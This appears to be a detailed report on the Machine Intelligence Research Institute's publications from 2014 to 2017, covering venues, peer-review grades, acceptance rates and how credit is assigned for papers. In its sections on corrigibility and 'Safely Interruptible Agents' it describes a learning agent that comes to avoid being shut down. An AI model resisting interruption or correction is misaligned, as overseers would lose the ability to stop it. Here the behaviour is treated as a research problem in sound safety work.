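# MIRI's publication record, venues and peer-review standing, 2014–2017

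## MIRI's research turn and the grades of academic publication

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In the mid-2010s it worked on the mathematics of AI alignment, the problem of building advanced AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people intend. Between 2014 and 2017 it issued about fifty papers, roughly half of which appeared only on arXiv (a public server for research papers), in MIRI's own technical report series, or as working papers. How much that matters depends on what sort of organisation MIRI was and on what readers can infer about a paper from where it was published.

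### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its original purpose was to create a "Friendly" self-improving AI, and it started a programming language for the work but cancelled it in 2003. After that it mostly did writing and advocacy. From 2006 to 2012 it ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the future of AI. Open Philanthropy, a funder that had MIRI's papers reviewed in 2016 and is now called Coefficient Giving, described the institute's main work in those years as articulating and communicating the problems of AI safety.

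The Singularity Institute turned to research at the end of 2012, when its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research" in the *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). Singularity University had bought the Summit, and the sale agreement required the institute to give up its name. MIRI (2013) announced its new name on 30 January. A month later, in MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013), the staff described a shift from "movement-building" to technical research. They seem to have followed through, since the direct outreach listed in MIRI's *2013 in Review* includes a new website and a few general-audience talks.

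In April, MIRI (2013) explained its turn to research. It said outreach had become less worthwhile, partly because the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a newer centre at Cambridge were taking it up with a university prestige that MIRI could not match. MIRI divided research into explaining existing ideas, strategy (how AI is likely to develop, and what might help) and work on Friendly AI. It divided the Friendly AI work into philosophy problems, which were too poorly understood to state precisely, and maths problems, which were precise enough to give to a mathematician. It put most of its effort into the maths problems.

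Part of MIRI's argument was that strategic work on AI risk seldom gets far in universities, because it is interdisciplinary and speculative and rests on assumptions that other researchers may not share. MIRI also said that a mathematician with the right background can work on a well-posed problem without caring about AI risk at all. Its evidence was that Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog. This is slightly odd evidence of academic traction, since no journal or conference was involved. MIRI also wrote that its explanatory papers had been useful because thousands of people read them on its website, not because many people came across them in journals or books.

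MIRI stayed small. Its budget was $950,000 in 2014, $1.65 million in 2015 and about $1.75 million in 2016. Open Philanthropy's investigators used a projection of $1.8–2 million for 2016, but MIRI took on fewer researchers than planned. In autumn 2016 its technical research staff consisted of six research fellows and one assistant fellow. It also had two interns and five research associates as research contractors. The associates were outside researchers affiliated with MIRI and often employed elsewhere. The staff count excludes Nate Soares, who became executive director in June 2015, because his job was mainly administrative, though he also did some research.

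Most of MIRI's money came from individual donors. Grants made up only $167,000 of the roughly $1.6 million it took in during 2015, so its income did not depend on publications the way a university group's usually does. Open Philanthropy placed MIRI in the effective altruism community, a movement concerned with doing the most good per dollar or hour, and called it "not a part of mainstream academia".

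### The Agent Foundations agenda

In December 2014 MIRI set out its research plans in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which described six research topics. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) listed a supporting paper for each. MIRI gave *Agent Foundations* its present title in July 2016 to distinguish this programme from a second one, on machine learning, that it had announced that May.

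Logical uncertainty is the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted. Reflection is the problem of how a system can have well-founded confidence in another system that reasons as it does, or better, without predicting everything the other will do. In MIRI's usage, decision theory is the attempt to define exactly what makes one action the best available, even when other agents are copies of the one deciding or can predict it well. A corrigible AI system does not resist or deceive the people trying to correct it or shut it down. The two remaining topics are how an agent should model a world that it is part of, and how it could learn what people value.

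Almost everyone reasons under logical uncertainty, though it sounds the least familiar of these. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball out of one of two chutes. Someone may know exactly which machine is inside but not where the ball will come out, because the machine is too complex to work through. Standard probability theory doesn't account for this uncertainty because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of each hypothesis.

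MIRI chose its topics partly because few people already worked on them, which made publishing harder. In peer review, independent specialists assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, and this works best in fields that have specialists. Open Philanthropy thought that relatively few people clearly had the right context to judge MIRI's technical work, which did not always fall within a recognised subfield. Some of the topics already had an academic literature, though. Philosophers had argued about decision theory for decades before MIRI took it up, and Haim Gaifman was publishing on probabilities for logical sentences in 1964.

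### What happens to a paper

Researchers call a journal or conference archival if its papers count as final, citable publications. Journals are the clearest example. An author sends a manuscript to an editor, who may reject it immediately or send it to specialist referees, often two. After reading their reports, the editor rejects the paper, accepts it, or asks for changes and sends the new version out for review again. Papers that survive the first round usually have to be revised. Acceptance means that the referees found the argument sound and worth publishing in the journal after the author had answered their objections. The process has no fixed end date, and in philosophy and mathematics it commonly takes many months. MIRI's *Revisions*, a list of dated versions of its papers, includes one example. Benjamin Levinstein and Soares presented *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on decision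 theory, in March 2017, and the version edited for *The Journal of Philosophy* dates from November 2019. Some of that time presumably went on rewriting, so the dates don't show how long refereeing took.

Selective computer science conferences do the same sort of review on a fixed schedule. The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), where MIRI had a paper in 2016, set a submission deadline of 1 March that year and promised decisions by 6 May, 66 days later. UAI asked reviewers to judge novelty, technical quality, potential impact and clarity. Review was double blind, so reviewers did not see authors' names or affiliations, which should have helped a little-known institute. Authors could not submit work already published or under review at another refereed venue, but they could submit work already released as a preprint or technical report, since those are not refereed.

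Under UAI's published calendar for 2017, submissions were due on 31 March, and reviewers then had five days to bid on the papers they wanted to review. Senior committee members proposed assignments, which the programme chairs settled by 15 April. Reviewers had a month to read the papers and write their reviews. Authors then had a week to respond, and reviewers had ten days to discuss. The senior members made their recommendations on 1 June, and authors received decisions on 12 June.

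Papers accepted at such a conference are published in its proceedings, whether they are presented as talks or posters. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, which Jan Leike wrote with MIRI's Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, was a poster at UAI in 2016 and is as much a UAI paper as any of the talks. It is less clear what acceptance shows about the mathematics, because UAI allowed only nine pages plus a page of references, and reviewers did not have to read supplementary material. When the proofs are in a supplement, reviewers may have found the result interesting and plausible without anyone checking each line.

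A workshop is a small meeting attached to a conference, and its papers usually get a lighter review than the conference's own. The organisers of the 2016 UAI workshops controlled their own format and content, "largely autonomous from the main conference". The suggested dates gave them ten days between receiving submissions and answering authors, which is enough time to decide whether a paper will start a good discussion but hardly enough to check a difficult proof. A workshop paper can often still be submitted elsewhere. IJCAI, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, exempted workshops with a limited audience and no published proceedings from its 2016 restrictions on what authors could submit.

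A preprint is a paper posted publicly, usually on arXiv, before or without peer review. arXiv's moderators can refuse a submission that is off topic or doesn't look like research, but they do not judge whether it is correct. A paper normally appears within days, with a date and a permanent identifier. The authors can replace it, but the older versions stay visible. MIRI's *Logical Induction*, for instance, went through three versions between 12 September and 2 October 2016 and a fourth in December 2017.

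A technical report is a numbered paper that an institution issues itself once its own people think it is ready, without outside review or even screening by moderators. The Agent Foundations agenda came out this way, as MIRI's technical report 2014–8. The number makes a report easy to cite, but it is not evidence that anyone outside the institution has read it.

Forum posts are the least formal grade. Alignment researchers used LessWrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky had founded, and later the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. Anyone with an account can post, and any checking is done afterwards by commenters. Their scrutiny can be serious, and faster than any journal's, but an outside reader can't easily tell whether a given post received it. When Muehlhauser counted the institute's output in 2012, he listed "30+ research papers" separately from dozens of original articles on LessWrong.

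One paper can move through several of these grades. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* was a technical report in January 2015, a workshop paper at IJCAI in 2016, and a chapter in the 2018 book *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*. The agenda also began as a technical report and became a chapter in a Springer anthology published in May 2017. Any count of MIRI's papers by grade therefore depends on its date, and one made in 2016 will look worse than one made a few years later.

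### Conferences or journals

Computer scientists mostly treat a paper in the proceedings of a selective conference as the finished publication. They may later expand it for a journal, but many don't. In philosophy, and in most of logic and mathematics, the journal article is what counts, and a conference talk is a step towards it. A philosopher would therefore give little weight to the 2017 presentation of *Cheating Death in Damascus* and a great deal to the article in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

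MIRI's topics span fields that favor journals and fields that favor conferences. Decision theory belongs largely to philosophers and logical uncertainty to logicians and probability theorists, while an AI researcher would look for work on corrigibility at a conference. A hiring committee in one field could therefore see gaps in MIRI's publication list that a committee in another would not. Neither kind of field gives much credit for technical reports.

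The acceptance rate, the share of submissions accepted, is the usual rough gauge of a conference's selectivity. The programme published by UAI (2016) lists 85 papers, 26 of them talks and 59 posters, but not the number of submissions. MyHuiban's *Conference Information*, an independent listing site, gives the same 85 papers out of 275 submissions. UAI provides official figures for 2015, and MIT's *Conference statistics* covers four machine learning conferences of 2016 that make a fair comparison.

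| Conference | Submitted | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAI 2015 | 291 | 99 | 34% |
| UAI 2016 | 275 | 85 | 31% |
| AISTATS 2016 (AI and statistics) | 537 | 165 | 31% |
| ICLR 2016 (learning representations) | 265 | 80 | 30% |
| ICML 2016 (machine learning) | 1,327 | 322 | 24% |
| NIPS 2016 (neural information processing, now NeurIPS) | 2,406 | 568 | 24% |

UAI was thus about as hard to get into as AISTATS or ICLR, and somewhat easier than the two largest meetings. Its standing was higher than its acceptance rate alone suggests. ConfIDent's *UAI* page lists an A*, the top grade, in the 2017 edition of CORE, a widely used ranking of computing conferences. In 2015, UAI accepted 12 of 22 submissions under "Principles", probably the nearest heading to MIRI's kind of work, and 39 of 120 under "Learning". Twenty-two papers is a small sample, but it gives no sign that UAI's reviewers were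 hostile to foundational work.

Acceptance rates are less informative for the smaller specialist conferences where MIRI's researchers also published, such as Interactive Theorem Proving (ITP) in 2015 and Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK) in 2017. Few people outside those fields are likely to submit to them, so the submissions are largely self-selected, and a conference can accept a high share of them even if its review is demanding.

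## Where the papers of 2014–2017 appeared

The publications list on MIRI's website has 50 entries for 2014 to 2017. Most are easy to sort by venue, but how a few are classified depends on the counting rules.

The table below counts each entry once, under the year MIRI gives it and in the most formal venue MIRI records. That year is usually when the paper first came out in any form. Andrew Critch's article on cooperation between programs, for example, counts under 2016, when he posted it on arXiv, although *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* printed it in 2019. An entry counts as a journal article once a journal has accepted it, and as a conference paper if a conference with published proceedings accepted a shortened version. Book chapters rank above workshop papers, which affects only *The Value Learning Problem*. It would otherwise be a seventh workshop paper.

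| Year | Preprint, report or working paper | Workshop | Conference | Journal | Book chapter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 17 |
| 2015 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| 2016 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| 2017 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 24 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 50 |

Just under half of the entries, 24 in all, appeared only in the informal grades. Fourteen are MIRI technical reports, eight are on arXiv only, and two are short notes or working papers. They include Katja Grace's 67-page history of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, a tutorial on Löb's theorem (a result in mathematical logic that MIRI used a lot), and an annotated bibliography. They also include three of the six supporting papers for the Agent Foundations agenda, those on logical uncertainty, on reflection, and on how an agent should model a world that it is part of.

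MIRI's own tallies from the time differ slightly from the table. In MIRI's *2014 in review* (2015), Muehlhauser counted 14 technical papers and reports and five on strategy, for a total of 19, compared with 17 in the table. One of his 14 was a series of blog posts, and MIRI now lists three others under 2013 or 2015. MIRI's list also includes two papers under 2014 that he left out.

MIRI's research was more informal than a count of its papers suggests. Researchers and collaborators made 139 top-level posts on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum in 2015, according to MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016), while the publication list has 14 entries for that year. The review also names four bodies of work from 2015 that had not been formally published. Two of them, Vanessa Kosoy's work on logical uncertainty and Yudkowsky and Soares's decision theory, later became papers on the list.

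MIRI has not updated every entry. Grace and four co-authors published *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a survey of AI researchers' forecasts, in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2018. MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda became a chapter in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2020). MIRI still lists the survey as an arXiv preprint and the agenda as a technical report. Reclassifying both as published would reduce the 24 to 22, so 24 is best read as an upper figure. Neither paper belongs to the Agent Foundations agenda.

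### The AAAI workshops

All six workshop papers in the table appeared at workshops of the AAAI conference, one of the main general conferences on AI, which is run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. MIRI had no paper in the conference's main programme in these years.

The 2014 workshop, Multiagent Interaction without Prior Coordination, was for people who design software agents that must deal with strangers without a protocol agreed beforehand. Patrick LaVictoire and five co-authors brought a paper on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. In their version, the players are programs that can read each other's source code. One such program cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem implies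 that this program cooperates with a copy of itself, and a program that always defects can't exploit it. The paper suited its audience better than most of MIRI's did, because it showed how programs could cooperate without a prior agreement.

From 2015, MIRI's workshop papers went to meetings on ethics. *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, appeared at the AAAI workshop on AI and ethics that January. Kaj Sotala, a MIRI research associate, had a paper there on how an AI system might learn humanlike concepts.

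Three more papers appeared at the 2016 workshop on AI, ethics and society. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares gave a formal model of Steve Omohundro's earlier informal argument that AI systems with very different goals would still tend to seek resources and would not leave people alone by default. Jessica Taylor proposed "quantilizers", which pick at random from, say, the top one per cent of a set of ordinary actions. They are less likely to choose an extreme action than an ordinary maximiser, which takes whichever action scores highest on its goal and is dangerous if that goal is slightly wrong. Sotala's second paper was about what human values are and how a machine could represent them.

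These ethics workshops drew AI researchers, philosophers and others interested in AI's effects on society. They were probably the best places at the time to find people who cared about alignment, but they were less suited to finding someone who could check a theorem about utility functions.

The subject got its own conference in 2018, when AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, held the first Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Ryan Carey, who had joined MIRI as an assistant research fellow in 2016, presented a paper on corrigibility there. MIRI lists it under 2017, when it appeared on arXiv. It counts as a conference paper, though two years earlier it might well have appeared at a workshop.

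### The conferences

Four of the ten conference papers appeared at the conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI), a small annual meeting that began in 2008. Its participants want to build or understand systems with general intelligence, whereas most AI researchers work on particular tasks. Springer publishes the proceedings. The meeting was at the edge of mainstream AI research, but its participants were familiar with the idealised models MIRI used. One was AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter defined to behave optimally across all computable environments and that no real computer could run.

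Fallenstein and Soares had a paper at AGI in 2014 on the problems that self-reference causes for an agent that can modify itself and is part of its own environment. Two more papers appeared there in 2015, both originally technical reports. One, by Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, adapted AIXI to environments that contain other agents as powerful as itself. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* was a shortened version of *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, the agenda's supporting paper on that topic, with a new title that is much more informative to specialists.

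The 2016 paper, on the Benford test, addresses one part of logical uncertainty: how an algorithm can assign probabilities that reflect patterns in mathematical facts it can't yet compute. For instance, a reasoner that has seen many digits of π should come to expect 8 and 3 equally often, even without a proof. Scott Garrabrant and his co-authors first released the paper in October 2015, two months before he joined MIRI's staff. Evan Lloyd presented it on behalf of MIRIxLosAngeles, according to MIRI's August newsletter (MIRI 2016). MIRIx groups met locally to study MIRI's agenda, so the paper was partly the work of volunteers.

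The other six papers went to five different meetings:

- **Logic, Rationality and Interaction (LORI), 2015.** Logicians, philosophers and game theorists attend this meeting every two years. It calls itself a workshop, but Springer publishes its proceedings, so the table treats it as a conference. It took a shortened version of a paper on reflective oracles, a device for agents that reason about each other.
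- **Interactive Theorem Proving (ITP), 2015.** This is the meeting for people who build and use proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs line by line. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, a research associate, presented work there on a proof assistant called HOL.
- **Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), 2016.** MIRI claimed two papers, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* and *Safely Interruptible Agents*.
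- **Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK), 2017.** Economists, computer scientists, logicians and philosophers meet here every two years to discuss what agents know and how they decide. Garrabrant and four colleagues presented a short account of logical induction, MIRI's main result on logical uncertainty.
- **AI, Ethics, and Society, 2018.** This is where Carey's paper appeared.

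Each choice of venue looks sensible. TARK is an obvious venue for a theory of reasoning under limited knowledge, and people who use HOL are the right judges of a paper about HOL. But the papers were spread so widely that no single audience saw much of the programme. Only the AGI conference had several. LORI, ITP and TARK each had one MIRI paper in four years, and their followers would have had little reason to connect it with papers elsewhere on the same agenda.

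MIRI's list also has no paper at NIPS or ICML, the two largest machine learning conferences, for 2014–2017. MIRI's staff attended both in 2016, according to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017). The first NIPS paper on MIRI's list dates from 2018, and Armstrong was again one of its authors.

### The journals

Seven of the 50 entries are journal articles, a respectable number for a small institute. That number is less impressive as evidence about the Agent Foundations agenda, because the four articles from 2014 are unrelated to it.

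The most substantial of the four is a 26-page study by Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of how well past predictions about AI had turned out, in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who led the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the six-page "Why We Need Friendly AI" for *Think*, a philosophy journal for general readers. Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard published a three-page article in *Communications of the ACM*, which MIRI called "the world's most-read peer-reviewed computer science publication". The fourth article, by Carl Shulman and Bostrom in *Global Policy*, is about selecting embryos for cognitive ability, not AI alignment. In his review of 2014, Muehlhauser listed all four under strategy, not technical research.

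Two more journal articles came out in these years, but MIRI lists them under 2013, when they were technical reports. *Physica Scripta* published a survey of proposed responses to catastrophic AI risk in 2014, and *AI & Society* published a model of an AI arms race in 2015. In total, journals published six articles from MIRI's list between 2014 and 2017, none of them about the research that MIRI described as its main work.

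The three articles on agenda topics took much longer:

| Paper | First public | Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Critch, on cooperation between resource-limited programs | February 2016 | *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*, 2019 |
| Kosoy, on probability estimates for hard computations | August 2016 | *Journal of Applied Logics*, accepted by 2020 |
| Soares and Levinstein, *Cheating Death in Damascus* | March 2017 | *The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020 |

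Kosoy's article, by then co-authored with Alexander Appel, still appears as "forthcoming" on a list that runs to 2025. Each of the three journals suits its paper. *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* is a standard venue for mathematical logicians, and *The Journal of Philosophy* is among the journals most respected by philosophers. These are arguably the strongest acceptances on the list, but they came too late to help anyone judging MIRI in 2016 or 2017.

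At the end of 2017, the census would have included 27 informal entries, 8 workshop papers, 9 conference papers, 4 journal articles and 2 chapters. The articles by Critch and Kosoy and Carey's conference paper were still preprints, so the informal share would have been 54 per cent instead of 48. *Cheating Death in Damascus* would have counted as a workshop paper because it had been presented only at the Formal Epistemology Workshop, and *The Value Learning Problem* would also have been in that category.

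### Double entries and outside authors

Some works have more than one entry. *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and his colleagues, appeared on arXiv and in abridged form as a technical report, and both versions are in the informal column. The 2014 workshop paper on program equilibrium has the same six authors and the same central result as *Robust Cooperation on the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an arXiv preprint from that year. Merging each pair and keeping the more formal version leaves 48 works, of which 22 are informal. The TARK paper presents the same theory as *Logical Induction*, and merging it too would leave 47 works, of which 21 are informal. That seems too generous, because the TARK paper is a brief account and most of the proofs are only in the long preprint.

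Nine of the 48 papers have no author who was on MIRI's staff at any point in the year MIRI gives for the paper. They are Sotala's two workshop papers, two papers by Kosoy, one technical report each by Benson-Tilsen and Paul Christiano (both research associates at the time), the articles on AI predictions and on embryo selection, and *Safely Interruptible Agents*. The count depends on the judgements that Shulman, who had written for the institute since 2009, was an outsider by 2014, and that Grace was an insider, although her project, AI Impacts, had its own earmarked money.

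| Way of counting | Informal | Workshop | Conference | Journal | Chapter | Total | Informal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entries, latest venue | 24 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 50 | 48% |
| All entries, as of end of 2017 | 27 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 50 | 54% |
| Double entries merged | 22 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 48 | 46% |
| Merged, without the nine outside papers | 19 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 39 | 49% |

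About half of MIRI's papers therefore stayed informal by any reasonable count. The journal count is less stable. It falls from seven to four without the outside papers, and two of those four are the short pieces in *Think* and *Communications of the ACM*.

Removing all nine papers is harsh, though, because MIRI began paying its associates in 2015 and Kosoy's work on logical uncertainty was clearly part of MIRI's research agenda. A university normally counts papers from research it pays for. It is harder to decide whether to count a paper when another institution paid the author's main salary.

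### Who gets credit for "Safely Interruptible Agents"

"Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016) is the clearest example of the difficulty of crediting a paper to one institution. It appeared at a good conference, Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), and got a lot of press attention, and three institutions had some claim to it. Laurent Orseau worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and was also a MIRI research associate.

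In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong ask how people can interrupt a reinforcement learning agent without teaching it to avoid interruptions. Such an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside for more reward. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot gets no reward on those trips, so it learns to stay inside, which nobody intended. This happens because the robot learns the rain and the shutdowns as part of its task.

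Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. Write π for the agent's ordinary policy, meaning its rule for choosing an action *a* after a history *h*, and π_INT for the behaviour that the operator imposes. The policy that the agent actually follows is then

θ·I(h)·π_INT(a|h) + (1 − θ·I(h))·π(a|h)

Here I(h) is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is a cap on it. The cap starts below 1, so that the agent can still explore, and rises towards 1 over time. The agent is safely interruptible if its ordinary policy ends up as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions.

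Whether a learning algorithm is safely interruptible depends on what it learns from. Q-learning, a standard method, updates its estimate of an action's value using the reward plus the value of the best next action, whatever the agent then does. An imposed action therefore doesn't distort the estimate, and Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under the usual technical conditions. A related method called Sarsa uses the next action the agent actually takes. If the operator forces that action, the interruption affects Sarsa's value estimates, so Sarsa is not safely interruptible. A small change fixes this by having Sarsa update, during an interruption, on an action drawn from its own ordinary policy. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the property for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment.

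Orseau and Armstrong's paper is on a subject close to MIRI's. Armstrong had earlier proposed compensating an agent so that it would be indifferent to an interruption, and *Corrigibility*, which he co-wrote, used that idea for agents whose goals might later change. Orseau and Armstrong thank people at all three institutions. On the title page, Armstrong lists the Oxford institute first, with an Oxford email address, and MIRI second.

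The institutions divided the credit differently in their announcements. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that "Oxford academics are teaming up with DeepMind" and introduced Armstrong by his Oxford fellowship. MIRI's blog post *New paper* (2016) called him "MIRI Research Associate Stuart Armstrong" and did not mention Oxford. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2016) gave both affiliations and linked to Oxford's press release. It also listed coverage by the BBC, *Newsweek* and others, much of which it called hyperbolic.

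In its autumn 2016 fundraiser, MIRI told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that its "research fellows and associates" had co-authored two papers at UAI, "a top AI venue". This was accurate, but a donor could easily have thought that both papers came from the team they would be funding. Gregory Lewis, who was critical of MIRI's record, welcomed the UAI papers in the comments but pointed out that one co-author, Armstrong, was, as he understood it, "principally supported by FHI", the Oxford institute. MIRI's review of 2016, published in March 2017, named both FHI and DeepMind.

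A donor's survey of the field, *2017 AI risk literature review and charity*, compared each organisation's output in 2016 with its budget, so it had to divide credit for papers among organisations. It credited Armstrong's work to the Oxford institute. It gave MIRI only partial credit for the grain of truth paper, because the lead author, Jan Leike, had been at the Australian National University. That seems a bit strict, since the other two authors were both MIRI research fellows and the proof relies on reflective oracles, which they had developed with Christiano.

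MIRI did not list everything its associates wrote. Its list leaves out a second paper by Armstrong on interruptibility, from 2016, which the survey's author discusses. It also leaves out a paper on self-modifying agents by Tom Everitt and colleagues, although that paper grew out of a MIRIx workshop. MIRI seems to have had no fixed rule for what to include.

If credit for each paper is split equally among its authors, and each author's share equally among his or her affiliations, MIRI gets a quarter of *Safely Interruptible Agents* and two thirds of the grain of truth paper. Its two UAI papers then add up to slightly less than one paper.

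## Three results on their way from working notes to print

MIRI's best-known research from these years falls into three lines of work. The papers on reflective oracles went from technical report to a selective conference in roughly a year. The main paper on logical induction is still a preprint, although a short account of it passed conference review. The work on decision theory led to an article in a leading philosophy journal and to one rejection, for which the referee later published his reasons.

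### Reflective oracles

This work began from an old question in game theory, whether players can learn to play well against each other just by watching. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave a partly positive answer in 1993. They considered two players who play the same game repeatedly. Each starts with a probability distribution over the strategies the other might follow, updates it as play goes on, and always makes the best reply to its current beliefs. Game theorists say these beliefs contain a grain of truth if each player gives some probability to the other's actual strategy. When this condition holds, play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy.

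The grain of truth condition is hard to meet because each player's strategy is a best reply to its beliefs, so the set of strategies that players consider possible has to include the best replies to beliefs about that set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example where this works. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until its opponent defects, and will defect from then on. The best reply is a strategy of the same kind. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat possible (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move), the best reply is no longer in the set. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set that does contain the best replies, and the literature already contained several impossibility results.

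The set of all strategies that a computer program could follow is an obvious candidate that fails. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows why with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that can read each other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes. If both predicted correctly, the loser would always do better by switching, so no pair of definite choices is stable. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will ever stop, doesn't solve the problem, because a program with one can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, an opponent that also has one.

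Their solution is a different imaginary device, the reflective oracle. A program can ask it whether some program M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and M may consult the oracle too. The oracle must return 1 if the true probability is above p and 0 if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer, possibly at random.

This freedom at the threshold prevents contradictions. For example, a program can ask the oracle whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always returned 1, the program would always output 0, and if the oracle always returned 0, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle returns 1 half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which puts it at the threshold, where any answer is allowed.

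An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions without simulating anyone. Let u₁ and u₀ be its payoffs from actions 1 and 0, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability is above one half, which is true exactly when action 1 is better on average.

In matching pennies, let action 1 be tails, and let q be the probability that the first player, who wants a match, plays heads. The second player expects q from tails and 1 − q from heads, so its program outputs 1 with probability q. If q were above one half, the second player would always play tails and the first would match it, making q zero, which is a contradiction. A similar contradiction rules out any q below one half. The only consistent oracle makes both players toss a fair coin, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein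 and colleagues prove more generally that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle produces it.

MIRI first issued "Reflective Oracles: A Foundation for Classical Game Theory" as technical report 2015–7. The long version went to arXiv in August 2015 and a shortened one to LORI, a logic conference. Technical report 2015–8, which applied reflective oracles to AIXI, became a paper at AGI 2015. Fallenstein and colleagues presented their result as a repair to the foundations of game theory. They argued that the standard theory starts from an explicit list of players, although real players are physical objects like any others. The complaint is reasonable, but probably few conference reviewers were looking for an answer to it.

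The 2016 UAI paper applied reflective oracles to the grain of truth problem, which game theorists had already named. Leike and colleagues consider the set of all strategies that a program can compute with the help of a reflective oracle. They prove that this set includes the best replies to a very broad class of beliefs about the set itself, which solves the problem. The 2015 AGI paper had stated one of the two main steps without proving it.

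Leike and colleagues also deal with the objection that the oracle is imaginary by showing that an ordinary program can approximate one. The program lists all possible questions and tabulates rounded answers to the first question, then the first two, and so on, with finer rounding each time. At each stage it can check in finite time whether the table breaks the oracle's rules. If no extension works, it goes back and tries another table. The answers eventually settle on those of a reflective oracle, though nobody can tell at any point how close they are. To show that the search never runs out of tables, their refereed paper relies on the earlier proof that a reflective oracle exists, citing an appendix of the long 2015 version, which is a preprint.

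The paper also considers players who don't know what game they are in. Suppose one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always plays heads. Either could win every round by adjusting. But a Bayesian player may start out nearly certain that any departure from its habit will bring zero reward forever, so it never experiments and never learns otherwise. Play approaches equilibrium if every player uses Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting on it for a while. The paper only summarises these multi-agent results and refers readers to Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), for the proofs. The thesis reached arXiv in November, six months after UAI's scheduled decision date.

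This version probably did well because MIRI could announce that it resolved "a longstanding open problem in game theory", a claim a reviewer could understand without having read anything about AI alignment. The paper also uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, with a small dictionary for game theorists, and Leike had already published on learning agents of the AIXI type. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) is an extended version with more rigorous proofs. It goes beyond the original's binary alphabet and adds an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

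### Logical induction

In April 2016 MIRI released two preprints that split logical uncertainty into two problems, and called them "perhaps our most significant results from the past year". *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* is about patterns. A reasoner should judge a new claim by how often similar claims have turned out true, even if it may wait arbitrarily long to learn each answer. *Inductive Coherence* is about relations between claims. For example, the probabilities that a program outputs 0 and that it outputs 1 on the same input should add up to at most 1 before anyone has run the program.

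A reasoner could do one task well and the other badly, and MIRI's researchers found the two methods hard to reconcile. Open Philanthropy had both preprints reviewed that year, and Soares (2016) replied to the reviewers in September in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*.

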